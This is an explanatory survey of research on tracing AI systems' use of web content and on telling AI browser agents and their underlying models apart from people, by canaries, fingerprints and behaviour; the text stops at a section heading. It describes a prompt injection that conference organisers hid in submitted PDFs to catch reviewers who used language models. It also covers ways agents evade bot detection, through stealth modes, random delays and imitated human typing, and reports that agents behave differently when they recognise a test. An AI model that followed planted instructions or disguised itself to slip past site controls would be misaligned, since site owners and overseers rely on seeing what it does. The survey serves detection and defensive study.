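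Suppose Brave's crawler visits a site in February, and in April a user asks Claude about the company described there. If Claude's search tool supplies the text from Brave's copy, the site owner's log shows only Brave's visit in February and nothing about Claude. An AI system can sometimes answer from the search results page alone. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* reports an explanation from a study by the company BuzzStream that some AI systems take titles and snippets from search results and never fetch the page.

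The experiment doesn't establish that the twelve chatbots ignored robots.txt. Website owners use the file to ask crawlers not to fetch pages in future. It has no effect on copies already made, and the crawlers had had two months to make them. The technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) points out. Few owners use the file to address AI companies anyway. Of the 569 startup websites in that survey, 467 did not mention any AI crawler in it.

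A returning crawler received the same ten facts each time, so the facts alone don't show whether it collected them before the file existed or in defiance of it. If the server had issued new facts on the day of the block, each repeated fact would have shown whether it was collected before or after that day.

Granite, Llama and Nova look more suspicious than the rest. They stopped returning content from the offline sites but still returned some from the sites with the blocking file, which is what would happen if they fetched pages live and ignored the file. But there are innocent explanations. A service might keep copies but use them only while the original site responds. The two tests also used different groups of ten sites, and Llama had repeated facts from very few sites to begin with. The server logs could settle this by showing whether those companies' crawlers requested pages after the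 file was added.

Duck.ai is the clearest case in the other direction. It returned content from both groups of sites at first, stopped after the restrictions were introduced in each, and resumed when the researchers lifted them. Step-3 also returned nothing during the restrictions, but it had returned nothing from either group in the first round, so this is weak evidence that the restrictions affected it.

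Direct tests of crawlers give some reason to favour the stored-copy explanation. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested which AI crawlers obeyed robots.txt on sites the researchers controlled. Seven did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. Of 23 crawlers run by third parties, 20 never requested it. Companies' policies have changed in the two years since these tests. According to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*, OpenAI now says in its documentation that its search crawler obeys the file, but it makes an exception for fetches that a user triggers.

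PPC Land also reports that OpenAI says its search systems can take about 24 hours to adjust to a changed file. But in the study, ChatGPT was still repeating the facts shown to its search crawler two weeks after the change. Perhaps the crawler rarely returned to such small sites and hadn't seen the new file.

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes a design better suited to catching live violations. The site gave each of twelve assistants its own private web address and read the server logs. If no crawler has seen the address before, there is no old copy of the page, so a request for it can only be a new fetch. This design can't detect an assistant that reads from an index, but Seiden's method is useful in that case.

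Live fetches remain common. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, studied the logs of glasp.co, which has separate pages for a large number of YouTube videos. In the four weeks to 23 November 2026, ChatGPT's user-triggered agent fetched tens of thousands of these pages. For 57.8% of them, the logs showed no visit from Google's or Bing's crawler in the preceding 28 days. The search engines may well have had older copies, but ChatGPT still fetched the pages from the site. The owner of such a site can see a lot of ChatGPT's activity but can't tell how much more goes unlogged.

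The same study gives a reason not to treat fetches as a measure of use. Some pages carried an article about the video and others were empty. The agent returned to empty pages at 0.84 times the rate for article pages, and that small gap shrank or disappeared in other versions of the analysis. But article pages received about 2.4 times as many visits from people sent by an assistant. The site had mostly written articles for videos already in demand, so the articles may not have caused the difference. Still, pages with similar fetch counts can evidently differ greatly in how much they contribute to what users are told.

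### Which parts of a page reach the model

Seiden and colleagues varied the facts by visitor. A tester can also put text canaries at known positions in one page to find out how much of it reaches the agent. Dachary Carey's Agent Reading Test does this for software documentation pages.

*Designing an agent reading test* (Carey, 2026) explains that asking an agent what it read fails because language models tend to be agreeable, and an agent that sees a list of criteria will find a way to claim that it met them. Carey's test instead gives the agent ten ordinary reading tasks on pages that contain unique strings. A scoring form awards up to 16 of the 20 points by comparing the strings the agent returns with the known set. A person awards the other four by judging the agent's answers.

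The missing strings are more informative than the total, because two agents with the same score of 12 can have different faults. Some strings sit at increasing depths in a long page, and others sit in tabbed panels. If an agent returns every string from the long page but none from the tabs, its software probably loses tabbed content. If it returns the tabbed strings but nothing from beyond a certain depth in the long page, the software probably cuts long pages short.

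Independent measurements suggest that such cut-offs are common and vary widely. In rhyannonjoy's *Testing Index*, the fetch tool in Anthropic's API cut pages off at about 100 kilobytes of rendered content. The coding tool Cursor cut them off at anywhere from 28 to more than 240 kilobytes, varying widely between sessions. The tests found no fixed limit for Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, but it returned excerpts ranked by relevance.

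A string can also be missing because one model summarised the page for another. In *Agent Reading Test*, a Hacker News thread started by kaycebasques, one commenter guessed that 90% of the agents people use would fail, because a cheaper model reads each page and passes only a summary to the main one. The summary would rarely include the strings. Carey replied that this was one of the main points of the test. In Carey's earlier experiments, according to rhyannonjoy's *Methodology*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used a small Claude model to summarise the fetched page before the main model received anything.

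In such a system, "it reached the model" is ambiguous, because one model gets the whole page and the model that talks to the user gets only a few sentences about it. A missing string shows that the string was lost on the way or that the agent failed to report it. Something may still have fetched the page, and a model may even have read it.

A random code unrelated to the user's question makes a poor text canary because it is the first thing a summary or relevance filter will drop. An invented home town is more likely to get through, provided somebody asks where the person is from. Seiden and colleagues asked one question about each fact, which probably helped their canaries get through.

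Carey also noticed that agents behave differently when they recognise a test. They retry more, look for workarounds and scan pages more carefully. Carey therefore advises making the evaluation less obvious, and suggests telling the agent that the documentation is being tested, as researchers do in usability studies with people. A high score from an agent that recognises the test may overstate how much it reads in normal use.

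### Marks that travel inside documents

Documents pose a similar problem to web pages, but there is no server log. Once an employee or a thief has a file, its owner doesn't see where the text goes. In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Raz and colleagues cite this incident, among other cases, as motivation for hidden identifiers that their filter looks for at the AI service.

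Marking the characters of a genuine document takes less than a millisecond, but an attacker can deliberately remove the marks. In a decoy document, a small language model writes the text and the identifier determines which words it picks, so an attacker would have to rewrite the text to destroy that layer. Layers can interfere with one another, and one combination cut recovery of the identifier after deliberate attacks from 97% to zero.

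Each identifier carries a cryptographic code that the filter verifies, so odd characters alone don't set off an alarm, and the tests produced no false positives. Raz and colleagues also tested the system against simulated ransomware that sends a victim's files to a language model to decide which are worth encrypting. The filter recognised the marked files and blocked them before encryption began. The filter would not stop ransomware that uses a model on the attacker's own machine, because the files would not pass through it.

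*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) caught, without the AI company's help, reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. Every submitted PDF contained a hidden instruction telling any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. This is a prompt injection, text planted in content that a model reads to make the model follow the planter's instructions. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the result into the review form, the two phrases were evidence that the reviewer had used a model.

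They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked each review, partly to rule out reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were commenting on it. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers.

With penalties like that, false alarms matter a great deal. The organisers drew each paper's two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer who never saw the hidden text could use both only by chance, however conventional the reviewer's prose. If a review happened to contain five phrases from the list, the chance that they included both of the paper's phrases would be about one in 1.4 billion. The check also compares each review only with its own paper's pair, whereas Seiden's script compared each answer with the facts of hundreds of visitors. Agarwal and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.0001 that the method wrongly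 flagged any of the reviews covered by the ban.

The number of violations it missed is harder to estimate. The method comes from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which reports that one kind of mark, an instruction to cite an invented paper, worked in 98.6% of the reviews that language models wrote. In ICML's own trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But those figures don't account for reviewers who altered the text. A reviewer could have reworded the review to remove the phrases or deleted the instruction from the PDF, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless offenders.

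## Telling AI agents apart by connection, browser and behaviour

Seiden and colleagues distinguished visitors to their websites only by user-agent string and network. A visitor's software also leaves traces in how it sets up an encrypted connection, which screen and processor its browser reports, and how it fills in a form.

Two studies measured how well such traces identify AI agents. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined the connection and the browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) also examined typing, scrolling and mouse movement. Both report almost perfect results, but only for a small number of agents on websites the researchers had built.

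Fayolle and colleagues set up ten test sites. Nine each had a different defence against bots or combination of defences, and the tenth had none. Every page showed a clock, an identifier that changed with each load, and a short form. In January and February 2026 the researchers sent six agents to fill in the form. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and the open-source tools OpenClaw and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' own computers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern ran on cloud machines, and Browser Use, another open-source tool, ran in both places. For comparison, the researchers also visited the sites themselves and sent older scraping and automation programs. They recorded 1,383 usable visits, at most 40 of them by people.

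They left out ordinary chat assistants, such as ChatGPT when it looks up a page to answer a question, because these typically send a bare request and run no scripts.

### Four layers of one visit

The server receives the visitor's network address before anything else. The site's owner can look up the address in commercial databases to see whether it belongs to a company that rents out servers and whether it has a record of abuse.

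The client then opens the encrypted connection with a message called the Client Hello, which is itself unencrypted because the two sides have not yet agreed on how to encrypt. The message lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) that the client supports. These lists depend on the program's encryption library, so they stay the same when the program puts a false name in its user-agent string. A widely used method called JA4 condenses the message into a short code. The codes below come from ChatGPT Agent and from a person using Chrome 144.

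```
ChatGPT Agent        t13d2812h2_a01be8c064b6_ef4b9b248d72
Person, Chrome 144   t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_d8a2da3f94cd
```

The t stands for TCP, the older of the two transport methods browsers use, and 13 for version 1.3 of the encryption protocol TLS. The d means that the client named the website it wanted. The next four digits count the cipher suites and extensions the client offered, which were 28 and 12 for ChatGPT Agent and 15 and 16 for Chrome. The h2 means that both asked for version 2 of the web protocol HTTP. The strings after the underscores are checksums of the lists. A visitor that claims to be Chrome 144 but offers 28 cipher suites is almost certainly something else.

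One program can produce several codes because the message changes when the browser resumes an earlier session or uses the newer transport, QUIC. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 codes. ChatGPT Agent always produced the code above, which no other tool produced. Claude for Chrome produced the same three codes as a person using Chrome 144, as expected of an extension that runs inside that browser.

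Once the connection is open, the client sends its request headers. Besides the user-agent string, these can include the user's preferred language, the page they came from, and a signature that identifies the sender. Skyvern was the only tool whose user-agent string named Microsoft Edge, and ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

Most browser properties are available only to a script running in the page, which can read the screen size, the number of processor cores, the fonts, and which permissions the browser grants, such as showing notifications. ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores. Wang and colleagues recorded the same two values in a separate experiment in California, so they are probably settings of OpenAI's machines.

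### How far each layer gets

To compare the layers, Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the visits to name the tool behind each one, then tested it on the remaining 20%. They left out the simplest scrapers, which run no scripts. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Skyvern, precision is the share of visits labelled "Skyvern" that really came from Skyvern, and recall is the share of Skyvern's visits that got the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

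F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Skyvern makes 100 visits, and the classifier labels 90 visits as Skyvern's, 81 of them correctly. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.81 and F1 is about 0.85. A perfect score is 1. When the classifier covers several tools, the reported figure is an average across them.

| Evidence | F1 | Main source of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | 0.540 | Local tools that share a connection |
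| JA4 code | 0.415 | Local tools that share a browser |
| Address and JA4 code | 0.791 | Local tools only |
| Headers and browser properties | 0.931 | Browser Use's two cloud modes |
| All of these | 0.993 | Almost none |

Cloud agents are easier to identify because their operators tend to run many similar machines. The IP address and JA4 code together correctly identified every cloud agent before any script ran. Local agents use the user's connection and often the user's browser, so the site has to rely on finer details of the browser's setup.

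These scores measure how well the classifier recognised set-ups it had already seen. All the human visits came from two Linux laptops, and each test used only about eight visits, a fifth of 40. The researchers also left the sites open to uninvited visitors for several months, and the classifier found no clear match between those visitors and any of the six agents. Most of them were crawlers that ran no scripts, so this result is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on a busy shop's traffic.

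### Where the user appears to be

A local agent's requests come from the user's own address, which usually gives away the town or region.

ChatGPT Agent always connected from Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union. The researchers work at French universities, so the address matched their region, but the study does not establish whether it would change for a user on another continent. Because the address belongs to a data centre, it can't narrow the user's location to a town.

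The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern had misleading IP addresses because they used residential proxies in the United States, which relay requests through ordinary home connections. Each agent's visits came from about 35 different networks, and a reputation service classed only 1% or 2% of the addresses as belonging to hosting companies. A shop that looked up the addresses would have seen American households, although the instructions came from researchers in France.

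A site owner can use the other layers to tell when to disregard the location, such as when the browser properties match cloud-hosted Skyvern. The browser's reported time zone is not a safe substitute. When Wang and colleagues ran Skyvern on a Mac in California, it reported New York's time zone, while the other agents on that Mac reported the correct one.

### Why disguises backfired

Crawl4AI and Browser Use offer "stealth" modes meant to make them look more like a person's browser. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, let both agents through in normal mode but stopped both in stealth mode. Results with other defences were mixed. For example, Cloudflare's bot controls stopped Crawl4AI in normal mode but let it through in stealth mode.

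An ordinary browser's values agree with one another because they all describe the same machine. A disguise changes only some of them, which can produce combinations that hardly any real visitor has. Crawl4AI put an old browser version in its user-agent string, but a script could still read the true version from the browser itself. Its stealth mode also invented referring pages and set the notification permission to a non-standard value. The stealth modes barely changed the JA4 codes.

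A more basic problem with Browser Use's stealth mode was that about 98% of its IP addresses belonged to hosting companies and had a record of abuse, whereas the normal cloud mode used home connections. Fayolle and colleagues could not tell whether the company intended this or made a mistake.

ChatGPT Agent has no advertised stealth mode, but Wang and colleagues found a similar contradiction in some of its sessions. It reported running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut for Windows and Linux, rather than the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

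In Fayolle and colleagues' study, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence when they used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Neither advertises a stealth mode, and both worked in the researchers' ordinary copy of Chrome. The classifier still recognised them, so the defences failed because of what they checked or how they responded, not because there was too little evidence. Developers of the other agents will find some of the mistakes that exposed them easy to correct now that they are public.

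### How agents type, scroll and click

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each. Claude for Chrome, Browser Use and Skyvern ran locally, as did OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which are browsers with built-in agents. ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus ran in the cloud. The researchers also recruited 56 students, who did the tasks on their own computers in 546 sessions. Every visitor got a private version of the site at a random address, which kept stray crawlers out of the data.

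The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 using 418 browser features. Using 50 behavioural features, it reached 0.999, or about one mistake in some 1,500 test sessions. It made no mistakes when it used both sets.

Browser features were less effective than in Fayolle and colleagues' study, at least partly because more of the agents shared a computer. On the researchers' Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. No student's fingerprint matched an agent's, but the students used their own computers. A person using the researchers' Mac might well have been labelled Atlas too.

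Text entry was one of the best behavioural clues, because the agents do it in such different ways.

| Agent | How it fills a text field | Average gap between keystrokes |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Comet | Trigger a paste by program | None |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None |
| Claude for Chrome | Changes the field's content directly, and types only if told to | Under 1 millisecond when typing |
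| Manus | Types | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Browser Use | Types | 5.3 milliseconds |
| Skyvern | Inserts all but the last 20 characters of a longer text, then types those | 9.5 milliseconds |

Browser Use also held each key down for about 10 milliseconds and typed roughly 65 characters a second, far faster than any human typist. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

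A page usually moves smoothly when a person scrolls and jumps when an agent does. Skyvern and Manus often went straight to the target item in zero milliseconds, probably because they located it from the page's underlying structure. Agents that work from screenshots tended to scroll in short bursts, apparently pausing after each one to process the view. ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students did on average, so a long scroll alone doesn't indicate a person.

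An agent's mouse pointer appeared at the spot the agent was about to click, with no path leading there, whereas the students' pointers left a continuous, curved trail.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) traced this kind of signal to the software that operates the browser. Many agents use Playwright, which issues clicks and keystrokes as commands, without the stream of small movements that a physical mouse or wheel produces. The signal survived every disguise the researchers tried. But it is evidence of Playwright, not of a language model's reasoning, and a plain script that uses Playwright would probably produce the same signal. The study could not settle this because it generated its ordinary bots from statistical distributions instead of recording real ones.

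Choudhary and colleagues found that three of four detectors trained to choose only between "human" and "bot" misclassified 30% to 39% of agent sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third option removed these errors. However, the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while the agent filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart.

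### Cloudflare's one in seven

Wang and colleagues then switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that many websites use for security and content delivery. The controls fully blocked only Manus, and the other six agents completed their tasks. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

The comparison with FP-Agent's seven out of seven is uneven because Wang and colleagues had trained their classifier on the same agents, doing the same tasks on the same site. Cloudflare had no such training data, and its controls have to work on millions of sites without blocking human visitors. The result is good evidence that a site owner can't rely on those free controls to stop agents, but weaker evidence that FP-Agent would do better in Cloudflare's place.

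Cloudflare blocked requests connected with three agents without stopping the agents themselves. While Claude for Chrome and Comet worked in the local browser, Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers also sent requests to the site, under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare blocked the server requests, but the agents kept working in the browser. It also blocked some requests under the name ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT Agent still finished its tasks.

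Side requests like these can still help a site owner. *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* (Cirlig and Abu Daula, 2025), written for the bot-detection company HUMAN, describes another. Atlas looked almost exactly like ordinary Chrome, but when its agent took control of a tab, the browser fetched the site's icon in a separate request whose user-agent string named ChatGPT Atlas. A site owner could match that request in the log to the visit by IP address and time, though OpenAI could remove this clue in any update.

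### Testing a score of 0.999

The score depends heavily on the tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. A site that bought such a classifier would similarly be using it on pages that differ from those in the training data.

Adding browser features brought the scores on an unseen task back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. However, the local agents ran on the same three computers in training and testing, so the classifier could recognise the machines even when the task was new. It could not do this for an agent running on a computer that was not in the training data.

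The number of human sessions also limits what a perfect score can show. A fifth of 546 is about 109. Even if a classifier labels all 109 correctly, its true rate of false alarms could be as high as 2.7%, because a classifier with that rate would still get through 109 sessions without an error about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.027)^109 ≈ 0.05

Suppose a shop receives 10,000 visits, 100 of them by agents. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, a classifier that caught all 100 agents would also flag about 270 people. The real rate may be far lower, but a test of this size can't rule out 2.7%. The uncertainty is larger still because the students did several sessions each.

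The classifier also has only eight possible labels, the seven agents and "human", so it must mislabel any other agent. The large gap between people and all seven agents gives some reason to hope that the label would not be "human", but the study did not test this.

Detection also takes time. Behavioural evidence took about three minutes to become fully useful, or about one minute when combined with browser features. An agent that opens one page, reads it and leaves may not do enough to be recognised.

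Developers can change an agent's behaviour. When the researchers told the agents to type instead of pasting, Claude for Chrome switched to keystrokes. Skyvern's 10-millisecond gap between keystrokes is a setting in its code. Browser Use's code specifies an 18-millisecond gap, but the site measured about 5 milliseconds, probably because the browser processed the keystrokes in batches. A fingerprint can therefore depend on the browser and the computer as well as the agent. In November, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) that publicly released agent detectors classified their agent's imitation of human input as human.

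*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial, independent check. The study ran six agents 30 times each through a series of small web exercises and had 30 people do the same. A classifier using behaviour again told the agents apart from one another and from people, this time with 100% accuracy. Its F1 score was only 0.74 with connection features and 0.79 with request headers. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked so similar at the network level that the classifier identified none of the Gemini runs from either kind of evidence.

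Kang and colleagues suggest that these three agents may share infrastructure, but it seems more likely that the browser was the common factor. The study used models that developers can connect to a browser of their choice, and all three may have been controlling similar copies of Chrome. If so, the result fits the other two studies, in which the connection and browser often identified the machine rather than the agent.

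The details of the behaviour differ between the two studies, however. ChatGPT pasted its text in Wang and colleagues' tests but typed it character by character in Kang and colleagues'. Skyvern typed up to 20 characters in one study and pressed almost no keys in the other. The products, versions and set-ups differed, so both sets of results may be right. But a classifier that had learned from Wang and colleagues' data that ChatGPT pastes its text could easily have misidentified it in Kang and colleagues' tests. These classifiers seem to recognise a particular version of a harness on a particular kind of page, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test theirs on later versions.

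The test's design also contributed to their perfect score. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last exercise in every run, and the classifier's inputs included which pages each visitor had opened. That clue would not exist on another website. All 30 people used one of the researchers' laptops. This protected their privacy, but it also meant that the network data labelled "human" largely described that laptop.

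### Agents that identify themselves

Some operators identify their agents, so sites don't have to guess. OpenAI identifies ChatGPT-User by name and publishes a list of the IP addresses it uses. Google began doing the same for Google-Agent in March 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026) reported that agents on Google's machines use that name when they browse and act at a user's request.

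Names are easy to copy, and lists of IP addresses have weaknesses even when the operator is honest. If an agent runs on rented cloud machines, its addresses belong to the cloud company, so it is hard to show who was using one at a given moment. Dedicated addresses are expensive to buy and may come with a bad reputation from an earlier owner.

Meunier and Major (2026), who work for Cloudflare and Google, give these as reasons for Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that uses cryptographic signatures, in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. The latest draft dates from September. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent uses the private key to sign part of each request, including the site's name and the times when the signature starts and expires, and sends the signature with the public key's address.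 The site fetches the public key, which it can keep for later visits, and checks the signature against it. A program that copies ChatGPT Agent's user-agent string can't produce a valid signature without OpenAI's private key.

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed the message. Anyone who intercepts the request may be able to reuse its signature on the same site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. The signature does not show that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised its actions. It also does not show that a language model is involved, since an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. Identifying the particular model requires other methods.

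The main limit of signing is that it is voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern as agents that do not take part. Even a participating company may sign only some of its traffic. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says this is true of Google-Agent, and advises sites to keep checking addresses and user-agent strings as well. A signature is therefore strong evidence about a signed visit, but the lack of one doesn't suggest that the visitor is a person.

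Operators also have a reason not to identify their agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites and changed only the user-agent string. About 21% of the sites refused requests labelled ChatGPT-User but served otherwise identical requests labelled Chrome. Only 0.5% refused requests labelled Firefox, and 5.7% refused requests labelled as an unknown bot.

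The researchers' requests did not come from OpenAI's published addresses, so a site that checked would have been right to treat the name they gave as false. Proof of identity made a large difference. Anthropic's real fetcher, calling from a published address, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it. Web Bot Auth could let smaller operators prove their identity in a similar way without buying addresses. It offers little to an operator who expects sites to refuse its agent even after verifying its name.

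## Identifying which model is behind a visit

FP-Agent, a study by Wang and colleagues, distinguished agent products by how they type and scroll. A site owner who recognises ChatGPT Agent or Claude for Chrome at least knows which company made the model. But harnesses such as Browser Use and OpenClaw can run models from many companies, so recognising the harness doesn't identify the model.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a website can identify an agent's model from its actions on the page. It often can, but only under conditions close to those in which the site's owner trained the classifier.

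### Fourteen models on Wikipedia and Amazon

The researchers added a script to each page that recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and moves between pages, and timed each to the millisecond. They left out network addresses, request headers and browser properties. The 14 models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two versions of Gemini, and nine open models that ran on the researchers' own hardware.

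All 14 models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot and turns its reply into a browser action. Each task began in a fresh browser with the same window size and allowed at most 40 rounds of screenshot and action. Any difference between two records should therefore come from the model or the machines that ran it.

The tasks came from four existing benchmarks. Questions in 2WikiMultiHop and FRAMES require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Tasks in WebShop and DeepShop describe a product that the agent has to find on Amazon and put in the cart. Each model attempted every task once. From each of the three larger benchmarks, the researchers used 150 tasks to train the classifier, 75 to tune it and 75 to test it. They split DeepShop, which has half as many tasks, in the same proportions.

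The classifier received 41 measurements from each session, such as the number of clicks and the average gap between them. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most accurate of the five classifier types tested. The table gives its F1 scores when the training and test tasks came from the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average F1 | Hardest model to identify | Easiest model to identify |
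|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHop | 0.79 | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.64 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.96 |
| FRAMES | 0.75 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.53 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.97 |
| WebShop | 0.74 | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.45 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.93 |
| DeepShop | 0.73 | Gemma-4-26B, 0.58 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.88 |

The paper's headline figure of 96% is for identifying one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one benchmark. Scores for identifying Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0.66 to 0.75, and those for GPT-5.4 from 0.68 to 0.92. Guessing at random among 14 models would score about 0.07.

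A model's skill at the tasks did not predict how easy it was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES test questions correctly and was identified with an F1 score of 0.69. UI-TARS, a small model built to operate screens, answered 3% correctly and was identified with a score of 0.90. It finished only 10 of the 75 questions within the 40-round limit, and reaching the limit so often may have made it easier to identify.

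Identifying the model also requires recording many of its actions. Across the four benchmarks, the average F1 score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, close to the 0.75 for complete sessions.

### Timing, and why random delays don't hide it

The classifier relied most on how much the gaps between events varied, the average gap between clicks, and the time before the first action. Between actions, the harness takes a screenshot, the model processes it and writes a reply, and the harness carries out the reply. A model that writes a lot of reasoning before each click leaves longer gaps, so a single session provides many measurements of this delay.

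An obvious defence is to make the harness wait a random time before each action. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried this with delays drawn uniformly up to a maximum. The original classifier became much less accurate as the maximum rose, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its accuracy on all four benchmarks.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why. Suppose each delay is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 5 seconds. The delays average 2.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5/√12 ≈ 1.44 seconds. Over 50 gaps, the standard deviation of their average is only

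1.44 / √50 ≈ 0.20 seconds

If random delays add an average of 2.5 seconds, a model that normally pauses for 6 seconds will appear to pause for about 8.5, and one that normally pauses for 8 will appear to pause for about 10.5. The original classifier may mistake the first model for the second, because 8.5 is closer to 8 than to 6. A retrained classifier learns the new averages, which are still two seconds apart, so random delays disguise a model well only when the classifier has few pauses to average.

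The retrained classifier also gave more weight to actions that a delay doesn't change. These included how widely the clicks were spread over the screen, what share of them landed on links, and how often the agent pressed keys such as Enter instead of typing text.

Telling every model to follow the same browsing procedure failed in a similar way. In a test with four models on WebShop, the instruction cut the classifier's F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, but retraining the classifier raised it to 0.96. Retraining requires labelled sessions recorded under the same defence, which an attacker can produce by running a public harness. This would be harder if the agent's operator kept the defence secret or changed it often.

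Because the classifier relies heavily on timing, it may partly be recognising the servers that run a model. The researchers tested this by running three open models with two serving programs. A classifier trained on one program scored 0.83 to 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 after training on both. The serving software therefore has some effect, but most of the signal remains when it changes. The researchers did not vary the hardware or its location.

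One result suggests that serving conditions may have mattered more than this test indicates. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.91 and 0.97 on the two Wikipedia benchmarks when the classifier had trained on the same benchmark, but 0.02 or less when it had trained on the other. No other model scored below 0.17 when the benchmarks differed. Perhaps something about how Qwen3.5-27B ran changed between the two rounds of data collection, and the classifier learned that. The researchers collected each set of sessions only once, so this explanation can't be tested with their data.

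### A different harness or a different site

The method's main limitation is that it doesn't transfer to a new harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six of the models through both Browser Use and Midscene.js. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other did about as well as guessing.

| Training data | Test data | Average F1 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | The same harness | 0.80–0.83 | 0.17 |
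| One harness | The other harness | 0.10–0.21 | 0.17 |
| Both harnesses | Either harness | 0.74–0.81 | 0.17 |
| One benchmark | The other benchmark on the same site | 0.41–0.56 | 0.07 |
| Both benchmarks on a site | Either of them | 0.71–0.81 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia or Amazon | The other site | 0.26–0.30 | 0.07 |

The harness determines which actions are available and adds its own delay to each one. If a classifier has been trained to associate eight-second gaps with Claude under Midscene.js, that association is useless under a harness that makes every model slower or breaks the work into different steps.

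Training on both harnesses solved the problem for those two, but the researchers did not try a third. A site owner would therefore need training sessions from every harness visitors might use. The owner could first identify the harness from product-level fingerprints and then apply a classifier trained for it. This seems feasible, but errors in the first step would carry over into the second. The researchers also assumed that the site owner already knew the visitor was an agent, and they included no human traffic.

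### Models missing from the training data

All the scores so far apply only when the visitor is one of the models the classifier was trained on. To detect a new model, the classifier must be able to label a visitor "unknown".

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by removing one model at a time from the training data and checking whether the classifier could tell that model's sessions from those of the other 13. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen session from the missing model looks less familiar to the classifier than a randomly chosen session from a known one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most models scored above 0.60, and the highest score was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on 2WikiMultiHop.

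A distinctive model can still be hard to recognise as new. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had a label for it, but without that label it scored below 0.5 on three of the four benchmarks, and as low as 0.38 on WebShop. The classifier apparently matched Seed's sessions to some other model more closely than many of that model's own sessions.

New models arrive often enough for this to matter. The study's OpenAI and Anthropic models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but by November 2026 researchers in this field were testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The original task also gets harder with more candidates. On 2WikiMultiHop, the average F1 score fell from 0.97 with two candidates to 0.78 with all 14.

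### What an attacker gains from the answer

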